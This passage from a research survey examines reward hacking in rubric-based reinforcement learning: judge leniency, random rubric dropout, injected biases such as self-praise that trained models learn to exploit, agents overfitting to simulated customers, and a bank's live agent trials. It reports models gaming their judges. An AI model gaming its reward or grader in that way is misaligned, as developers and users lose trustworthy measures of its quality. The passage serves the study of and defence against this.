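*Rubric Dropout* therefore examined the answers. Late in training they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content, and every science answer ran up to the length limit. That makes a real decline the more likely explanation. The science result is also more convincing than the medical one. The peak is the highest of about 30 readings, so chance probably exaggerates it a little. That could explain part of the medical decline of about 3 points, but hardly the 21.5-point fall in science.

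At step 600, when the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse was true for only 2.5%. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. Random error would have produced a more even split.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The same reduced rubric applies to all attempts at a question, so their rewards remain comparable. A habit that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns a reward only at the steps where that criterion counts. Tests always use the full rubric.

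The table gives the outside judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
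| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The training reward on the full rubric was nearly the same for these runs, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have had no reason to choose one version over the other. For the 8-billion-parameter model in science, the reward averaged 94.8% with all criteria and 95.7% with half of them left out, while the outside scores differed by 7 points.

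The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, but the researchers did repeat the run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with about half the criteria left out. The repeat scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erased the largest medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than the difference between those two runs, but nobody has repeated them.

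Leaving out criteria mainly slowed the decline and had little effect on a model's best score. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 with all criteria and at 69.8 with half left out, both well above the later averages. A developer who regrades regularly can keep the checkpoint near the peak and gain more than leaving out criteria would add to a longer run. Leaving out criteria is more useful to a developer who can't afford frequent outside grading.

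Leaving out criteria at random is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a separate 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups raises that to 50%. In every pair of runs the paper compares, the version with grouping scored higher with the outside judge, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, again in the 4-billion-parameter medical setting, falls to about 0.9 points when the two runs of each version are averaged.

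### Biases that the researchers added themselves

An outside judge only hints at where the training judge goes wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* removes this uncertainty by adding a known bias to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Because the program records the two terms separately, the researchers can see when the model starts getting the bonus and how the ordinary score changes.

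They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions with each of the four features. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it never did, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. A bias towards politeness could therefore be among the first that a service agent exploits, because polite conversations are often good ones.

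Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the added bias raised it to 47.4. The ordinary judge also has biases of its own, but the researchers can track only the one they added. An artificial bonus of this size may also be easier to find than a real judge's subtler preferences.

### Small gains under another judge

Most developers report much smaller improvements than these experiments produce, and a second judge can change the conclusion when the improvement is small. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, reports training a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complex instructions using rewards from Gemini 3 Flash. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795 (p = 0.032). When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers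 from the same two versions of the model, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.243).

The smaller figure doesn't show that Gemini's bias inflated the first one, because two other things also changed. Rao and Callison-Burch had picked the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, so part of the 0.039 was probably luck. They also generated new answers, whose quality would have varied by chance. The effect sizes they report imply a standard error of about 0.017 for the first gain and 0.020 for the second. The two gains differ by 0.016, so chance alone could easily explain the drop. The 95% interval for the second gain runs from about −0.02 to +0.06, which includes both zero and the original 0.039.

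Regrading the saved answers with GPT-5.4-mini would have isolated the judge's effect. This would have taken roughly 1,200 short calls, since there were 162 answers with about 7.4 criteria each.

Changing the judge made a larger difference in another experiment in the same paper. A language model rewrote the instructions that another model followed when reviewing scientific papers, using the judge's comments as feedback. When Gemini graded the reviews, their score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 achieved with instructions written by experts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded them, again using newly generated reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, below the experts' 0.78. The improvement was clear with both judges, but it shrank from 0.38 to 0.16 and no longer put the rewritten instructions ahead of the experts'. Only ten papers were reviewed, so neither judge's scores reliably show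 which instructions were better.

Outside judges can also support a reported gain. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions into better search queries. One version earned a reward only for finding passages that contained the answer, while others also earned one from a judge whose rubric captured financial experts' opinions. A separate model then answered the original question from the passages found, and two outside judges rated that answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric.

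On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating with three passages was 0.743 for the version without the rubric reward and 0.755 for the best version with it. With ten passages, the figures were 0.753 and 0.762. One outside judge's ratings averaged about 0.64 and the other's about 0.86, but both rated every version trained with the rubric above the version trained without it. They gave their highest ratings to different rubric-trained versions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three is best.

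This test is further removed from the training reward than most. The training judge graded search queries, while the outside judges graded answers that a different model wrote. A query that only scored well with the training judge would have been unlikely to improve those answers. Bansal and colleagues also measured, without a judge, how often the top three passages contained the answer. This rose from 71.9% to 74.0% of the 9,000 test questions, or about 185 more questions. The improvement is small, but three different measures support it.

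### Judges of service conversations

Two studies use judges to grade service conversations, but neither regrades an agent's conversations from before and after training. They show how developers check a judge and which questions that check doesn't answer.

*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trained a banking support agent against a simulated customer that learned to provoke mistakes. The training judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored each conversation at the end. Before training, the researchers compared this judge with GPT-4o-mini on 38 conversations. The two were almost equally good at detecting whether the problem had been resolved (F1 scores of 0.807 and 0.821, where 1 is perfect). Their overall scores correlated at 0.78, with an average offset of 0.50.

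Narayanan and colleagues then tested the agent on 12 fixed scenarios. A conversation passed if the agent looked up the account first, chose the right tool, ended the call properly and earned a reward of at least 2.0. The pass rate rose from 25% to 50%, and the average reward rose from 1.58 to 2.16. The judge's score is part of that reward, so the test uses the same judge as training. The threshold is also a problem, because even a constant offset in the judge's score can push conversations over it.

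Program checks give firmer evidence because they don't depend on the judge's opinion. The agent chose the right tool in 75% of the scenarios before training and in all of them afterwards, and it looked up the account first in 83% instead of 58%. However, 12 scenarios are too few to show that the agent would rarely choose the wrong tool. The share of outright failures stayed at 33%, because procedural and conversational failures replaced wrong tool choices.

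*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* compares a judge with τ-bench's end-state check, which is more reliable than another judge. Its method, RubricForge, uses conversations with known outcomes to improve the judge's rubric, then tests the judge on other tasks. The most important measure is the false-pass rate, the share of failed conversations that the judge passes.

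The paper treats false passes as the priority because they can let a broken agent reach customers, while a false failure usually only means repeating the attempt. False passes matter even more when the judge supplies a training reward, because each one rewards the agent for a failed conversation, and the agent may learn to produce more such conversations.

RubricForge lowered the false-pass rate, the share of failed conversations that a judge passes, from 17.3% with a generic judge to 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The difference is only three conversations, which implies that the generic judge passed 9 of 52 failed conversations and the RubricForge judge passed 6. The two judges' overall agreement with the end-state check didn't differ significantly (p = 0.248). The finding is therefore suggestive at best, but the false-pass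 rate is worth using in other experiments.

An end-state check is also an incomplete standard for measuring a judge's accuracy. If the agent skips the confirmation but the final database is correct, a judge that fails the conversation is counted as wrong. Developers who tune a judge to match the check could train it to overlook the errors they wanted it to catch.

### Why agreement before training can disappear

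Training favours the mistakes that a judge misses, so a judge that agrees with experts beforehand may agree with them less afterwards.

Suppose an untrained agent handles 50 of 100 conversations correctly. In 45 of the failures it refunds the wrong item, which the judge always notices. In the other five it announces a refund it never made, which the judge always misses. The judge is right about 95 of the 100 conversations, so it looks excellent. After training, the agent still handles 50 correctly, but now it refunds the wrong item in 10 of the failures and announces a refund it never made in the other 40.

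| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations handled correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Conversations that the judge passes | 55 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts by the judge | 95 | 60 |

The agent's score has risen by 35 points without any improvement in service, and the judge's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 60% even though the judge hasn't changed.

The medical experiments suggest that modest differences between judges before training can become large ones during training. On answers labeled by medical experts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 on macro F1 (out of 100). When the same two models supplied the training reward, the exploitation rate reached 65% with GPT-4o-mini and never exceeded 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The check before training identified the better judge, so it is worth doing, but the four-point difference gave little indication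 of how much the exploitation rates would differ.

Narayanan and colleagues do not report a second check of their judge on the trained agent's conversations. In the refund example, 9% of the passes are false before training and 44% are false after it. Reading 50 passing conversations from each version would almost certainly reveal a change that large, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 15%.

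### Weaknesses that judges share

The main objection to this method is that an outside judge may have the same weaknesses as the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this objection with experiments. The researchers used one large model as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its preferences, and then trained models against those smaller judges. Judges that didn't reason before giving a verdict were easy to exploit, and the reference judge's scores revealed the problem. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge, but much of that success didn't reflect better answers. These models also scored well with other judges and on popular benchmarks.

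A high score from an outside judge is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar case. A model that had learned to praise its own answers fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, but its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

Using several judges helps less than you might expect from their number. Each member of the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against labels from medical and science experts, the panel members' macro F1 ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the training judges that the panel was supposed to check, scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the same range. Experts also disagree with one another, so the judges' errors explain only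 part of the gap between these scores and 100. Still, the panel members' agreement with one another doesn't prove that they are right. The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, so nobody knows how well the panel would match them on answers from a model trained to satisfy a rubric.

A weak judge can make a panel worse than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three judges on chatbot conversations with reference labels. Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1%.

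If the training judge and the outside judge overlook the same fault, both give the trained model too much credit, and the outside judge detects too little exploitation. Shared weaknesses therefore cast little doubt on the declines in *Rubric Dropout* and in the weak judge's medical run, and the true declines may have been larger. They are mainly a reason to doubt favorable results, such as an outside judge confirming most of a reported gain.

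A favorable result from regrading needs support from a measure that doesn't rely on a language model's opinion. Bansal and colleagues had one, the share of searches that found the answer. For a service agent, a developer can compare the company's records with the trained agent's conversations that every judge passed. If the agent promised a customer $54.04 and the order shows no return, the judges were wrong to pass that conversation.

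## Conversations with other simulated users and with people

Comparing an agent's promises with the company's records removes the judge's opinion from the test, but the simulated user's replies still help determine which records the agent changes. An agent can therefore overoptimise against a simulated user even if the grader never makes a mistake.

### How the simulated user affects the reward

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, a customer named Aarav Anderson wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available but is reluctant to share personal information. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares how a person and several language models played Anderson. The person asked why the agent needed a name and zip code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away. MIMESIS-9B, a simulated user that Phan and colleagues trained, kept refusing and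 finally asked for a transfer. The agent may not change an order until it has identified the customer, so even a perfect agent talking to MIMESIS-9B would have left the order unchanged and failed the end-state check.

The simulated user also influences when the conversation ends. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user can stop a training conversation by signalling that it has what it wanted. Otherwise the conversation ends when it strays too far from the task or reaches 50 turns. If a simulated Davis signalled satisfaction as soon as the agent promised the return, the order's status would still be "delivered" and the attempt would fail.

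For one task, the reward that training tries to raise is

expected reward = Σ P(trajectory | agent, simulated user) × R(trajectory)

where the sum covers every possible trajectory. The grader supplies R. The simulated user affects P, the probability of each trajectory, so replacing the user changes the expected reward even if R stays the same.

Suppose a refund depends on a detail that some customers volunteer and others give only when asked. The simulated user volunteers it in 90% of conversations, while people volunteer it in 50%. Training makes the agent quicker when it has the detail but less likely to ask for it when it doesn't.

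| | Success if the customer volunteers the detail | Success if the agent must ask | Overall, simulated user | Overall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| After training | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |

The agent improves by 11.5 points with the simulated user but gets 2.5 points worse with people. All of these grades are correct. New tasks or an outside judge wouldn't reveal the problem if the same simulated user still played the customer.

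### The same simulated user at two temperatures

Zeng and colleagues tested for this problem with a reward that depends entirely on database records. They count the rows that appear in only one of two copies of the database, ignoring technical fields such as timestamps. If D is the difference between the starting database and the correct final one, the agent's progress after step t is

P_t = 1 − min(remaining difference, D) / (D + ε)

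where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A successful tool call earns P_t − P_(t−1). If the database rejects a call because it breaks a business rule, the agent gets a fixed penalty.

Suppose a return requires the agent to change the order's status and add a refund record. The changed row counts twice, once for the old version and once for the new, and the added row counts once, so D is 3. Changing the status brings progress to about 2/3, and adding the refund record brings it to 1. An attempt succeeds only if the remaining difference is zero, so politeness can help the agent only by changing what the customer does next.

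Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of their own task collection in two separate runs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. At 0.1 the model almost always picks the most likely words, so the customer phrases things in much the same way every time.

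The agent trained with the predictable customer earned a higher training reward and reached it sooner. A predictable customer may simply be easier to serve, so these results alone don't show that anything went wrong. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench at several points in training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| Agent trained with | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
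|---|---|---|
| Customer at temperature 0.1 | Score stayed high | Retail score peaked around steps 600–700, then fell sharply |
| Customer at temperature 1.0 | No decline | Score held or rose, and eventually overtook the other agent's |

The final-state grader was the same for both customers, so it can't account for the fall. Memorised tasks are an unlikely explanation because the τ²-bench tasks were new to the agents and the score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held steady. GPT-4.1 being a harder customer can't explain the fall by itself, because the agent trained at temperature 1.0 faced GPT-4.1 too and did not decline. The remaining explanation is that the low-temperature agent came to depend on how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaves. The rise and fall resemble the curves that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models, although here the reward came from a database comparison.

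What the agent learned is less clear. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it found ways of phrasing questions that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent may instead have become used to one customer's wording and grown worse at understanding others. Reading the conversations with GPT-4.1 from before and after the peak would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also compares only one agent at each temperature, so another pair of training runs might put the peak elsewhere or show a smaller fall.

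The result affects how to interpret LOGIGEN's own headline score. Its best 32-billion-parameter agent passed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 80.0% for GPT-5, which was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Training used a temperature of 1.0, which was more robust in the experiment, but the two agents were still tested with different simulated customers.

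### Nine customers the agent had never met

A single unfamiliar simulated customer has its own quirks, so Phan and colleagues tested with nine. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent for 100 steps with GPT-5.5 as the user, then repeated the training with MIMESIS-9B as the user. They had built MIMESIS-9B from human conversations, including 2,155 in which people reported what they were thinking, and had trained it to show 13 difficult behaviours, such as adding requirements late or leaving a question unanswered.

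Neither training user was among the nine test users, which included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several small models built to imitate people. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B had the higher overall score with all nine. It averaged 29.5, against 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5, and its lead ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points. It scored higher even with GPT-5.6, the test user most closely related to GPT-5.5.

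The overall score covers eight environments, most of which have little to do with customer service. It is also not the plain mean of the eight scores that Phan and colleagues list, so the size of the lead is hard to interpret. The results for each environment are more informative.

| Environment | Used in training? | Test users with which the MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher / the same / lower |
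|---|---|---|
| Function | Yes | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Persuade | Yes | 8 / 1 / 0 |
| Travel | Yes | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| τ-bench | Yes | 5 / 2 / 2 |
| Turtle | Yes | 3 / 0 / 6 |
| Intention | No | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Search | No | 8 / 1 / 0 |
| Telepathy | No | 4 / 1 / 4 |

(The tie in Persuade arose because Claude Opus 5 refused to play its role, which gave every agent a score of zero.)

The advantage also appeared in two of the three environments that Phan and colleagues kept out of training. On τ-bench, the only one of the eight environments built around customer service, the average score rose from 14.1% to 15.6%, or two or three more tasks out of 165. They also tried a training method in which another model writes coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts. This raised the overall average to 31.1 and improved results with all nine users, but the τ-bench average fell to 14.3%. These results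 are weak evidence that a more realistic training user produces a better service agent.

The nine users' agreement shows that the overall ranking doesn't depend on one test user. But they all tested the same agents, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if the agents were trained again. The τ-bench scores also depended heavily on the test user. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 passed 9.1% of the tasks with two of the small models as the user and 21.2% with Claude Opus 5. That 12-point range is about eight times the average difference between the two training users.

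### Customers whose words go missing

Changing the model that plays the customer changes many things at once, including vocabulary, patience and how well the model follows its instructions. Bao and colleagues changed only how much of the customer's message reached the agent, keeping the task and the customer's goals the same. Their program splits each customer reply into sentences and, with a chosen probability, replaces each sentence with a marker indicating that it was inaudible. The model playing the customer still receives its own full reply, with no indication of what the agent missed.

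They trained agents with complete replies and with incomplete ones, then tested each agent under both conditions. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | τ²-bench retail, complete replies | τ²-bench retail, 40% of sentences masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% of sentences masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
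| With 40% of sentences masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with complete replies helped even when some of the test customer's sentences were masked. It raised success on τ²-bench by 7.2 points with complete replies and 9.2 with masked ones. On ToolWOZ, the gains were 8.2 and 5.6 points, respectively. This experiment shows no sign of the decline that LOGIGEN found with an unfamiliar customer. However, the trained agents still scored 11 to 13 points lower with masked replies than with complete ones, a drop that a developer testing only with complete replies would have missed.

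Training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help. Agents trained this way scored lower in 22 of 24 comparisons on τ²-bench, and averaged 7.2 points lower across all 24. Those comparisons reuse two training runs and one set of tasks, so they are far from 24 independent results. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or masking more sentences as training went on, didn't improve results by more than the usual variation between runs.

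The τ²-bench results come from only 34 tasks, so one task is worth almost three points and the sampling error is large. These are 10 development tasks and 24 previously used test tasks. If earlier results on those tasks influenced how Bao and colleagues designed the training, the scores may be somewhat too high. This reuse matters less for comparisons between agents, because every agent faced the same tasks. For a later part of the study, Bao and colleagues set aside 70 separate ToolWOZ test tasks.

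They also investigated why missing sentences do so much damage, and found that the agents had trouble recognising which missing detail mattered. Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask roughly five times as often after a masked turn, but changed success by less than two points. They then took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at the point where a needed detail seemed to be missing, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%.

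This led to a training method in which the agent notes what the task requires and what it still lacks. The program compares turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation, so a useful question can earn more credit than a pointless one. With a 2-billion-parameter model on ToolWOZ, this method scored 76.8% when 40% of sentences were masked, and plain GRPO scored 72.0%. With complete replies, the same two agents scored 84.1% and 78.7%. Better credit for individual turns helped with both kinds of customer, which harder customers alone had not done.

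These customers are still artificial because the agent sees a marker wherever a sentence is missing, while a person who forgets to mention a gift card leaves no marker. Bao and colleagues report that the trained agents sometimes acted without confirmation, which the task reward doesn't measure. Testing with a different customer wouldn't reveal this unless the developer also added a criterion for it.

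A single cross-test can also mislead because the result may change with further training, as it did in one exploratory comparison. Bao and colleagues trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own customer, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

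### People in place of the simulated customer

Agreement among simulated users is limited evidence about people, because the models may share the same unrealistic habits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated users with people directly. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks from the original τ-bench. Three separate groups covered the full set of tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, and the automatic check was the same.

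GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That 14-point gap is probably a little inflated because it uses the highest rate from many simulated users, but the direction is clear. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with the four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated role instructions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the simulated customer is more realistic.

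People and models also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a common choice of simulated customer.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start and to stay calm when something went wrong. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a model might begin with a full name, email address, order number and date. The researchers argue that these behaviours make the agent's job easier. That is plausible, but they measured the customers' behaviour and the agent's success without changing one behaviour at a time. GPT-4o's results also complicate the explanation, because its style was far from human but the pattern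 of successes it produced was among the closest to the human one.

The people also rated each conversation, and their ratings often conflicted with the end-state check. They rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful, and 33% of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong because they can't see the database and may believe in a refund that never happened. The check can also be wrong, because it can reject a reasonable alternative outcome and some of the original tasks contain errors. A test with people therefore needs both the records and the customers' opinions.

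The 14-point gap would distort a before-and-after comparison only if training changed it. This study can't show whether training does, because it tested one finished agent. The participants were also acting from written instructions, with no money of their own at stake, so they may have been more patient than a customer waiting for a real refund. They are still much better evidence about human behaviour than another language model.

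### Matching simulated customers to the human record

Developers can use the human conversations as a standard for choosing a simulated user. A simulated user can give the agent the same overall success rate as people do while overstating its success on some tasks and understating it on others. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent passes 80% of the easy tasks and 55% of the hard ones with people, and 95% and 40% with a simulated user, so its overall success rate is 67.5% with both.

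*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* therefore sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in group) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|

In the example, the error is 0.15 even though the averages are equal. When the researchers compared the human groups with one another, the error was 0.081, which shows roughly how much error comes from chance and differences between people. The error was 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.172 for GPT-5.1.

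Phan and colleagues report 0.069 for MIMESIS-9B and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. The difference between 0.069 and 0.081 could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that MIMESIS-9B is more human than people. Phan and colleagues also say that GPT-5.5 was the agent behind the 63.6% human success rate, but the study that collected the human conversations used GPT-5.2. If the simulated conversations used the newer agent, part of the apparent difference between simulated users and people comes from the agent. The same problem affects the finding that success rises to between 82.4% and 84.4% when current leading models play the customer.

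Making one behaviour more realistic can make the simulated customer less realistic overall. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect its findings about people and tested the new version on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. MIMESIS-9B's refusal to identify Anderson is similar, because the person had also shown reluctance but the model took it too far.

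Calibration can also become outdated as the agent trains. A simulated customer may match people when it talks to GPT-5.2 and still have weaknesses that another agent will find after hundreds of training steps. The developer has to repeat the comparison with the trained agent, just as they have to recheck a judge's agreement with experts after training.

### Training with simulated users, then testing with people

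The missing comparison is between agents trained with different simulated users and then tested with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for writing assistants, which use no tools and have no database to check. The researchers trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act as a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages real people sent to chatbots.

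Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with several simulated users and then with 283 people. The people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model of human messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
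| Score with the model of human messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with a model of newer human messages, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

With the role-playing model as the test user, both trained assistants appear equally good and about 20 points better than the untrained one. People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the role-playing model. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of human messages to both of the others, choosing it over the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%). The two trained assistants differed only in the simulated user they were trained with, so that preference is good evidence that the choice of training user affects which assistant people prefer.

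Tests with a simulated user not used in training ranked the trained assistants correctly but overstated the progress of the one trained with the role-playing model. That assistant gained 12 points in these tests, while people saw no overall improvement. The simulated users may explain only part of the gap, because the judges that supplied the training reward also scored these tests. The human test replaced both the user and the judge, and it covered a narrower set of writing tasks.

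On a benchmark based on real chatbot conversations, Suh and colleagues also found that a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on human messages did. Using a more capable model to play the customer may therefore do little to make the training more realistic.

A service-agent version of this experiment could keep the end-state check, so that a change of judge would not affect the comparison. People would play the same customers as the simulated user, both with the agent from before training and with the trained agent. The developer would then compare the agent's gain with people to its gain with the simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* suggests limiting the cost by running the full set of tasks with simulated users and having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain.

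## Trials on live customers

In a live trial, a company randomly assigns real customers, rather than people playing a role, to different agents and compares the results. The customers, their requests and usually the measure of success all differ from those in training, so an agent can't do well just by exploiting the training judge.

Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech ran live trials of an agent that answers bank customers' questions about a referral programme, which pays bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can look up applications and search company documents but can't change records. At each turn, it can answer, ask a question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or send an unrelated request back to general routing.

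### T-Tech's reward

The agent learned through GRPO, with past replies by human operators as a guide. Copying those replies would have been risky, because operators can see records that the agent can't. Of 8,680 factual claims in the operators' replies, the agent's sources fully supported only 74.8%. The reward therefore treats truth and completeness separately:

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r) · w_rule · w_traj

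- p (precision): how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the facts in its answer
- c (coverage): how much of the operator's verified information the answer includes, with a cap if the answer misses what the customer wanted
- r (retrieval): 0.2 × p × the share of the necessary document sections that the agent retrieved
- w_rule: a factor that falls from 1 to as low as 0.4 as rule violations and similar faults add up
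- w_traj: a factor that shrinks if the agent writes too much or ends its turn in the wrong format

T-Tech's own quality assessors identified the faults behind w_rule when they reviewed and commented on 674 answers. Stoianov and colleagues turned the recurring complaints into ten checks with weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Violations of disclosure rules, such as telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn, carry the highest weight.

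Suppose an answer has a precision of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.5, and the agent retrieved every section it needed. The first part is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.52, and retrieval adds 0.16, for a total of 0.68. One disclosure violation lowers w_rule to 0.7 and the reward to about 0.48. If the agent also wrote 10,000 tokens, twice the limit, over several steps, w_traj would be 0.25 and the reward would fall to 0.12.

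Both terms of the sum contain p, so an answer with no supported facts gets no reward, however complete it is. In a plain weighted sum, completeness could make up for the lack of supported facts. Rule violations carry a smaller penalty, since even the worst combination leaves 40% of the reward.

### One judge model in training and testing

The offline test uses 500 recorded conversations kept out of training. T-Tech's old bot had failed to handle these conversations, so a human operator had taken over. The agent writes only the next response in each one.

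GPT-5.5 grades the agent's answers in both training and testing. In training, it compares several answers to the same customer and scores their precision and coverage. In testing, it reads one answer at a time and flags any that contains an unsupported fact, distorts the evidence or breaks a rule. It also decides, under separate instructions, whether the answer addresses the customer's need. The test therefore uses held-out conversations and different grading instructions, but the same judge model and many of the same criteria.

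On this test, the judge flagged 8.6% of the final GRPO agent's answers and 13.6% of the answers from an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate GPT-5.5. The imitating agent had also benefited from this judge, which had removed flagged answers from its training data. Three other models then regraded both sets of answers, and each flagged the GRPO agent less often. Their flag rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.5% for the GRPO agent and from 4.5% to 14.5% for the imitating agent. Human assessors later reviewed live conversations without knowing which agent had written them, and found unsupported facts in 0.6% of the GRPO agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitating agent's. The improvement in factual accuracy is therefore real, even though training and testing used the same judge model.

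Stoianov and colleagues warn that their offline results may still be too optimistic because they repeatedly used the same 500 conversations to choose rewards and checkpoints. They checked the two agents on 500 conversations from two weeks later, where the flag rates were 7.1% and 11.2%. The GRPO agent's advantage shrank from 5.0 to 4.1 points, a change that chance could easily explain. Reusing the same conversations for selection probably inflated the measured advantage only slightly.

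### The candidate that won offline and lost live

Another version of the reward favoured answers that resembled good operator replies. Stoianov and colleagues sorted conversations into 15 scenarios, each with a template for the ideal answer. A judge scored how closely each answer followed the template's steps, level of detail and tone. A mixture of 70% style and 30% attention to the customer's need replaced coverage in the reward.

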